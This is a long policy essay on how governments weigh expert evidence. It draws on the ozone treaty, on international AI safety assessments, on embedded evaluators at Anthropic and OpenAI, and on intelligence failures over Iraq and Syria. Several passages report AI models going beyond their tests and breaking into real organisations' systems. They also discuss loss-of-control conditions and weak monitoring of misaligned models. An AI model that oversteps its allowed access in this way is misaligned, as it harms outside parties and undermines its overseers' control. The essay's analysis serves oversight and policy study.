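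In 1988 the EPA published its full estimates, which put the Montreal Protocol's cost to the US through 2165 at $21 billion and its benefit at $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer. If the US had made the same cuts alone, the benefit would still have been $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost. Even if the EPA set the dollar value of a death avoided in 2165 too high, it would have had to overstate the total benefit about 65-fold before acting alone stopped being worthwhile. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion before the signing.

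Proof of the cause came only after the treaty. In August and September 1987 NASA flew aircraft from southern Chile into the hole. Their instruments measured a sharp drop in ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction Molina and Rowland had described. The team announced its first results two weeks after the signing in Montreal. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

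The Montreal Protocol required members to review their limits at least every four years using new assessments. The first review panels reported in 1989 that industry could do without nearly all CFCs by 2000, and in London in June 1990 the members agreed to phase them out completely by that date. They also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, which helped persuade China and India to join. In 1992 industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Scientists who assessed the recovery for the UN in 2022 expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

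### Rival explanations of the treaty

In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas credited an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to promote. Atmospheric scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme agreed, and some of them helped to write the American negotiating position. Haas's account explains why the US asked for cuts of 95% when the models predicted fairly modest losses. It explains the timing less well, because many of the same people held much the same beliefs in the early 1980s and had no success.

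Edward Parson's explanation in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) fits the timing better. Before 1986 there were several competing assessments, and each government could quote the one that suited it. The joint assessment ended this. Parson also stressed the technical panels of 1989, on which engineers from companies that used CFCs worked out together what they could replace. They knew far more about the alternatives than any regulator did and learned from each other's solutions.

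Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, put more weight on diplomacy in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). A negotiator could be expected to take that view, but the trade rules and the idea of starting with a moderate cut and tightening it later were both important to the outcome, and no scientific assessment contained either.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the US supported the Montreal Protocol because it was an extraordinary bargain for the country, and that American producers expected to do well out of substitutes. The EPA's figures support the first half. The second half needs qualifying, because in 1987 the substitutes were neither cheap nor on the market. DuPont had wound down its research on them around 1980, when no new rules were in prospect, and in 1986 it said it would need about five years and a market that only regulation was likely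 to create. Some of the cheapest solutions came after the signing. In January 1988, for example, AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent derived from citrus fruit. Governments in 1987 had only a reasonable expectation that substitutes would turn up at a bearable price.

Sunstein's account also depends on Parson's more than it may seem. The EPA needed an accepted estimate of how much ozone CFCs would destroy to count the skin cancers avoided, so the favourable balance of costs and benefits depended in large part on the assessment.

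DuPont's motives are still disputed. It had reason to fear that the US would regulate alone, since an environmental group had sued the EPA to make it act. An international treaty would at least bind DuPont's European rivals too. DuPont may also have hoped to lead the market for substitutes. However, neither consideration seems likely to have changed much between 4 and 24 March 1988, whereas the scientific evidence had changed a great deal.

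Accounts differ most over the Antarctic hole. Benedick and Parson both wrote that the negotiators left it out of their deliberations, because nobody could yet explain it and a treaty based on the wrong explanation might have collapsed. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole created a sense of crisis that made precautionary action look reasonable, even if nobody cited it at the table. This is hard to test, since the hole and the joint assessment appeared within a year of each other and both came before the American proposal and the industry's first change of position. Litfin is probably right about the mood, because the hole showed that the models could underestimate ozone loss. But it did not determine the size of the cuts, and DuPont gave up CFCs only once scientists had explained it. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, whose source was clear within days, led to two international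 conventions within five months. An alarming event seems to have much more effect once experts agree on its cause.

### Agreement without much action

Climate change is the obvious test of these explanations, because climate scientists have agreed at least as firmly and governments have done much less. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. By 2021 its Sixth Assessment Report called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet, and governments approved the sentence. Yet the climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 obliged industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average, but the US never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and doesn't oblige it to meet that target. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did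 in 1990.

An epistemic community and a respected assessment are therefore not enough to make states act. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs far more than phasing out CFCs did. CFCs were a small business for a handful of chemical companies, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Sunstein cited estimates that Kyoto would have cost the US $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. These figures came from one economic model, and later research generally puts the damage from warming higher, but they help explain why the Senate was so unenthusiastic.

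Expert consensus, even if incomplete, can remove one excuse for doing nothing, which is that the problem may not exist. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about how much ozone CFCs would destroy and could not explain the Antarctic ozone hole, but they agreed that rising emissions would do damage, and that was enough for a first cut in CFCs. Consensus can't lower the cost of a measure or compensate those who lose by it, and the negotiators could not have used chemistry alone to choose between a 50% cut and a 95% cut. An assessment should therefore help most when a tolerable measure is already on the table and its opponents mainly argue that the facts are in doubt. Reporting and testing duties for AI might fit this description. A long halt to AI development looks much more like the climate case, whatever experts end up agreeing on.

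### Two assessments of AI

Two bodies now try to do for AI what Watson's group did for ozone. Both of them depart from the IPCC's procedure.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau of scientists, mostly from governments' nominees | The chair | The UN General Assembly, which appointed all 40 members |
| Who has the last word | Governments, on the summary | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
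| What happens to dissent | Authors rate their confidence in each finding | Members of the advisory panel can add their own views | No member has to endorse every point |
| How often it reports | Every six to seven years | About once a year, with updates in between | Once a year, with short briefs in between |

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on scope and wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, the chair decides, and those who object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

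The procedure is fast. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between the two full editions, the team twice thought the field had moved enough to justify an update, on capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) and on safeguards (Bengio, *Second Key Update*, 2025). Speed matters more here than it did for ozone. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can carry out on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it more than triples in a year and would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's.

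The weak spot is the chair's power. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction and is one of the most prominent people warning about AI. Giving him the last word is a little like giving Sherwood Rowland the last word on the ozone assessment. Bengio did include well-known sceptics. Sayash Kapoor helped write the second edition and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser; they wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed drafts. These are good signs, but they depend entirely on the chair's restraint.

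The other problem is the absence of US support. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) lists an official from the US Department of Commerce on its advisory panel. The second edition's list of nominating countries includes China but not the US, which commented on drafts and then declined to support the result. In the ozone case, American agencies organised the joint assessment and American diplomats pushed for the treaty. No other country could easily take over that role for AI, since American companies build most of the leading models.

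On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report the disagreement openly. Some experts find human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report doesn't show how many experts hold each view or which view has better evidence, so a minister could read it as an even split or as a few dissenters against a majority. An IPCC-style rating would have helped, though the authors might have had to argue about it for months.

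The International AI Safety Reports do better at explaining why experts disagree. The 2024 interim version attributed many of the disagreements to different expectations about how fast AI would improve and what society would do to limit the risks. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control: an AI must be capable of undermining human control, be inclined to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Researchers can investigate each condition separately. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed to undermine human control.

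The UN panel is more political. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and approved its members the following February by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and the European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Oweke reports that governments had fought over the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide it and more say in choosing the experts, and richer countries resisted any such influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a smaller committee of experts. The final resolution was vague and left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. Governments did agree that technology companies should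 not influence the panel, although the Council on Foreign Relations article points out that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, so their agreement on these warnings would be a rare case of consensus between experts from the United States and from the rivals that worry Washington most. But it is hard to tell how far they agreed, because members serve in a personal capacity and do not have to endorse every point, so any of them could have rejected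 these warnings. The panel's consensus would be more convincing if it published dissents by name.

The wording of a consensus text can also hide a dispute. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act without mentioning the people who build them. He fears that laws using this definition will obscure who is responsible. His complaint about the definition seems fair, although he acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment.

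In September the panel published its first short brief, on the AI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during testing by OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. These are nearly the same three conditions as in February. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It published this sensible assessment within months of the event, which the IPCC could hardly have done, though Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

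The February and September documents define "loss of control" differently, which can make the evidence seem to have changed more than it had. In February the term meant that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The September brief sets a much lower bar, a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The two bodies also aren't independent of each other, so a government shouldn't count them as two separate confirmations. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the February edition.

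No government appears to have based a binding measure directly on either body's work. Both bodies deliberately avoid making recommendations. The UN panel's preliminary report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, but that meeting was a dialogue, not a negotiation. The next annual report is due for a second dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, rather than the panel, told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. California's 2025 reporting law does draw on an expert assessment, but the state's governor had commissioned it.

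The ozone assessment had two advantages that the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lack. When it came out, governments had already agreed to negotiate limits and set a date for doing so, and the protocol then required them to review those limits whenever the experts reported. The evidence was also open to anyone who could put instruments on an aircraft. The AI report and the UN panel summarise existing research, and AI companies hold much of the information needed for an assessment. The panel observed that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

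## Getting evidence from the companies that hold it

The company that builds a frontier model has the best evidence about it, such as how it behaved in training and what it does inside the company before anyone else can use it. The company also stands to gain or lose a great deal of money by releasing the model. Cigarette makers and oil companies were once in a similar position, and historians know a lot about what they did with their evidence because courts, leakers and journalists eventually obtained their files.

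### Cigarettes and oil

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed cancer research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Eleven months later, soon after meeting in New York, the cigarette makers ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying they believed their products did not harm health and promising to pay for more research. In 1963 the chief lawyer of another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

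Outsiders got most of these papers through a leak and a lawsuit. A paralegal secretly copied about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's documents, which reached researchers and newspapers in 1994. By 1998 the state of Minnesota had forced the industry to hand over millions more. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. American cigarette packets had carried a mild warning since 1966, but Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes until 2009, 56 years after Teague's review. Concealment explains only part of that delay, because for the last 45 of those years Congress had the US Surgeon General's official finding, announced in 1964, that smoking causes lung cancer.

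Exxon's record is less clear-cut. In July 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, told senior managers that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humans were changing the climate. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) compared the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 with what happened, and judged between 63% and 83% of them accurate. Yet in October 1997, two months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, Exxon's chief executive told an oil congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than 20 years before. Journalists published the internal papers in 2015. ExxonMobil replied that critics had picked out the damaging passages. Its scientists had in fact published much of their work in journals. The US adopted its first national limits on carbon dioxide from cars in 2010, 33 years after Black's briefing.

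In both cases, independent scientists could establish the main danger without the companies' help, by following smokers or measuring the air. The companies' files mostly proved that their doubts were insincere. Outsiders had far more trouble finding out how cigarette makers controlled the dose of nicotine, because this happened inside the factory. Much of what a government wants to know about AI is also hard to learn from outside the company. Outsiders cannot repeat a very expensive training run or observe a model that the company has not released.

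### Ways of getting the evidence

The easiest method is to let companies publish what they like. Anthropic's second risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, contains some unflattering admissions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse.

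But a company can't disclose incidents it hasn't found. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling records for an outside evaluator. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A legal duty to report incidents, such as California's, would not have revealed the January incident any sooner, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it. Such a duty works best when a company knows about an incident and would prefer not to disclose it.

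Whistleblowers can supply some of the missing evidence, as the tobacco case shows. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. California's 2025 law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but protection helps only if an employee has noticed the problem and thinks it serious enough to risk a career over.

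Companies can also hire evaluators, who may find what employees overlooked. But a paid evaluator wants to be hired again. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many that later failed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially.

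Government testing avoids the conflict of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published an account of the incident itself in August. It had made the incident possible by deliberately leaving the model connected to the internet with its cyber safeguards off, which it no longer does. Even a skilled government tester usually sees only the finished model and learns little about how the company trained it or uses it internally.

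Few governments have many skilled testers. National security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey said that officials lack the capacity to evaluate AI independently and so depend on the vendors. The voluntary American review of models before release can't do much to reduce this dependence unless the reviewers can tell when a company's test is bad.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

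METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had deeper access to these companies than any other outside group whose work is public. Its reviews of Anthropic started small. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted versions of its draft report, and the reviewers acknowledged that their practices would not work against a developer who tried to game them. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely framed to provide much evidence about risk.

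In the October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

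If the risk is low because the models are too weak, it may not stay low as they improve, so the speed of improvement matters a great deal.

METR measured that speed in its next study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

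Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

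A government can't tell from the benchmarks alone whether progress has doubled or barely changed. METR was persuaded partly by evidence it could not publish. Staff impressions would not have settled the matter either. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times METR's estimate for the models themselves.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence involved, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts.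 In the spring, METR had studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, with access to their most capable internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, apart from some exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic probably redacted more from the later assessment because evidence about how fast a company is improving its models can also show others how to improve theirs.

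Anthropic's reason is plausible, and people who worry about an AI race should want some of these details kept from rivals. But that reason doesn't apply to a government that can keep a secret. Drug regulators routinely read manufacturers' trade secrets. A government could appoint a few officials to read the full version and say publicly whether they agree with METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and too small to be a meaningful check, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR openly says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The group also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

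Gyges is right about the company's power over its evaluator. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR could only report this. METR also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its supervisor to leave. The charge that METR is too friendly is less convincing. METR rejected the reasoning of one Anthropic report in May and criticised another in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November study, added that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that was too friendly would probably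 have avoided at least one of these criticisms.

### The terms at OpenAI

Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

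OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same level of access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups, each with a defined task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme but said it did not meet Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI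 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October review | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it (it did neither) |
| Anthropic, November study | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Redact anything non-public (it removed most of the best evidence) |
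| Anthropic, resident team | Workspace, equipment and internal tools for six people | Require redaction of certain sensitive findings, but not veto it |
| OpenAI, Apollo's pilot | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems for six people over four months | Ask for redaction of confidential material and for a delay |

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a finding. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of published findings, but it also means Apollo can't rely on an employee alone for something the company would rather not confirm. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Delay matters more for AI than for tobacco, since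 a report on a model may come out after the company has replaced it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential, and Apollo needed that right within three weeks. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) says the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement, but they know there is a dispute. If Apollo had been barred from discussing the limits, readers might have taken a report that found no problems as good news about all of OpenAI's models.

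### Telling exaggeration from concealment

The tobacco companies concealed a danger, whereas critics such as Kayser-Bril and Trent suspect AI companies of exaggerating one for their own benefit. OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 offers some precedent. The company withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, and when it released that version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been honest caution, but it also brought OpenAI good publicity.

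A company may exaggerate what its models can do, which investors like to hear, while hiding how poorly it monitors them. A government should therefore ask about each claim separately and give more weight to admissions that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's admission of an eleven-month gap in its filters.

The most direct way to test whether a company is exaggerating is to compare what it says in private with what it says in public. A company that exaggerates would be less worried in private. Anthropic looks slightly more like the tobacco companies, whose executives were more worried in private, on the one point where outsiders can make this comparison. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this more likely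 too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference is small, and far less serious than denying that nicotine is addictive, but a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to round down or to redact evidence that its research was speeding up.

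Evaluators' findings can also test a company's claims about danger. If outsiders with good access keep finding less danger than the company announced, it was probably exaggerating, and if they keep finding more, it was concealing something or didn't know. The October review points towards concealment or ignorance, since the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. But one review of one company is weak evidence, and people who choose to work at METR are probably more worried about AI than most. The test would be more convincing if some evaluators were sceptics like those who took part in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

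A government learns much less from a company's refusal to grant access, because companies that exaggerate risks and companies that conceal them both have reason to keep inspectors out. Dated forecasts would help more. A regulator could require each company to submit sealed copies of its internal predictions about its next model, including the dangerous abilities it expects and how often its monitors will fail, and open them a year later. If a company regularly predicted dangers in public but not in its sealed forecasts, or the reverse, it would need to explain the difference.

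## Judging secret evidence about another state

A government can order a company on its own territory to open its files, but to learn what a rival state is doing it has to rely on spies, satellite pictures and intercepted messages. Analysts condense these into a few pages for leaders who seldom look at the raw material, and the public usually learns little until after the decision. A warning that another country was close to building a dangerous AI would probably reach a president as a summary like this.

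### How analysts write down a disputed judgement

In 1951 American analysts agreed to call an invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from one in five to four in five. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts this and argues for tying such phrases to numbers.

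American intelligence agencies now use a standard scale that matches words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sets out the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain has a similar scale with different ranges.

| American phrase | American range | Nearest British range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0–5% ("remote chance") |
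| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% ("highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 40–50% ("realistic possibility") |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 80–90% ("highly likely") |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95–100% |

An American analyst can call an event with a 44% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying.

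Analysts also rate their confidence in the evidence, as the IPCC does. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very probable". But the original rules didn't define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University says agencies have used them inconsistently.

Analysts must also describe how good their sources are, separate what they have learned from what they assume, consider other explanations and tell readers where agencies disagree. In a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal joint assessment, a dissenting agency can print its own view alongside the majority's. Leaders can also ask for a *red team*, a separate group that tries to reach a different conclusion from the same material. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, largely because of the attacks of 11 September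 2001 and an estimate about Iraq.

### Iraq, 2002–03

In September 2002, while President George W. Bush was making the case for confronting Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of its weapons. US intelligence agencies had not written a comprehensive joint assessment since December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report. They finished this one in about three weeks. In *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), they judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and with moderate confidence that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked.

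The evidence was much weaker than this suggests. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traced nearly all the information about mobile biological laboratories to one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The main nuclear evidence was an attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought rockets more likely, and the tubes matched the size and material of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the army's experts on conventional weapons wrongly considered them a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its view.

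The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It found no "compelling case" that Iraq had a coherent nuclear weapons programme, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its programme. A minister who counted dissents would have found only one agency against the nuclear judgement, although two had rejected the main evidence for it. No agency dissented on chemical and biological weapons.

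The public version of the assessment left out most of these doubts. The secret version began with the words "We judge that", while CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public version, simply asserted that Iraq had continued its programmes. In the secret version, the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile, which they estimated at 100 to 500 tonnes. The public version gave it as probably a few hundred tonnes, as Kerr notes in *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD*, and left out the admission. The Australian Parliament later published a copy of the secret judgements that marked the words missing from the public version.

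UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who was looking for chemical and biological weapons, had found no stockpiles but could not account for everything Iraq claimed to have destroyed. He wanted some more months for inspections. The US and Britain invaded on 20 March.

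The inspectors probably had the best evidence available, because they could visit the sites. But analysts had learned in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from them, and they did not want to be fooled again. According to the WMD Commission, they came to require proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. Hardly any discovery could then have changed their minds. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, for example, the analysts called this a cover story.

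After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles beyond some old shells. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The tubes were for rockets. The WMD Commission called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements, and found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change them. Its mandate did not cover how politicians then used the intelligence, but two British inquiries did examine this. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence and dropped important caveats. John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

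### Syria, 2007

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed American officials dozens of photographs of a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, and told them it was a nuclear reactor. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb it. American satellites had already photographed the building, but analysts couldn't tell what it was for. The Israeli photographs showed the inside, which closely resembled a North Korean reactor that produced plutonium for bombs. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official described how analysts had matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images to confirm that the photographs came from that building.

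Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how the Americans, wanting to avoid another intelligence failure like Iraq, set up two red teams with opposite instructions. One was a private analyst with a security clearance, told to show that the building in Syria was a reactor. He didn't know where it was, but within days he recognised a North Korean design. The other was a group of senior CIA analysts told to prove that it was something else. They spent a week considering whether it was a chemical weapons plant, a missile site or a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative they could find was a fake reactor. If anyone had made a similar effort over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the explanation that they were for rockets would at least have been a serious rival.

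According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), CIA director Michael Hayden then told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for ten years. He reported medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor and low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

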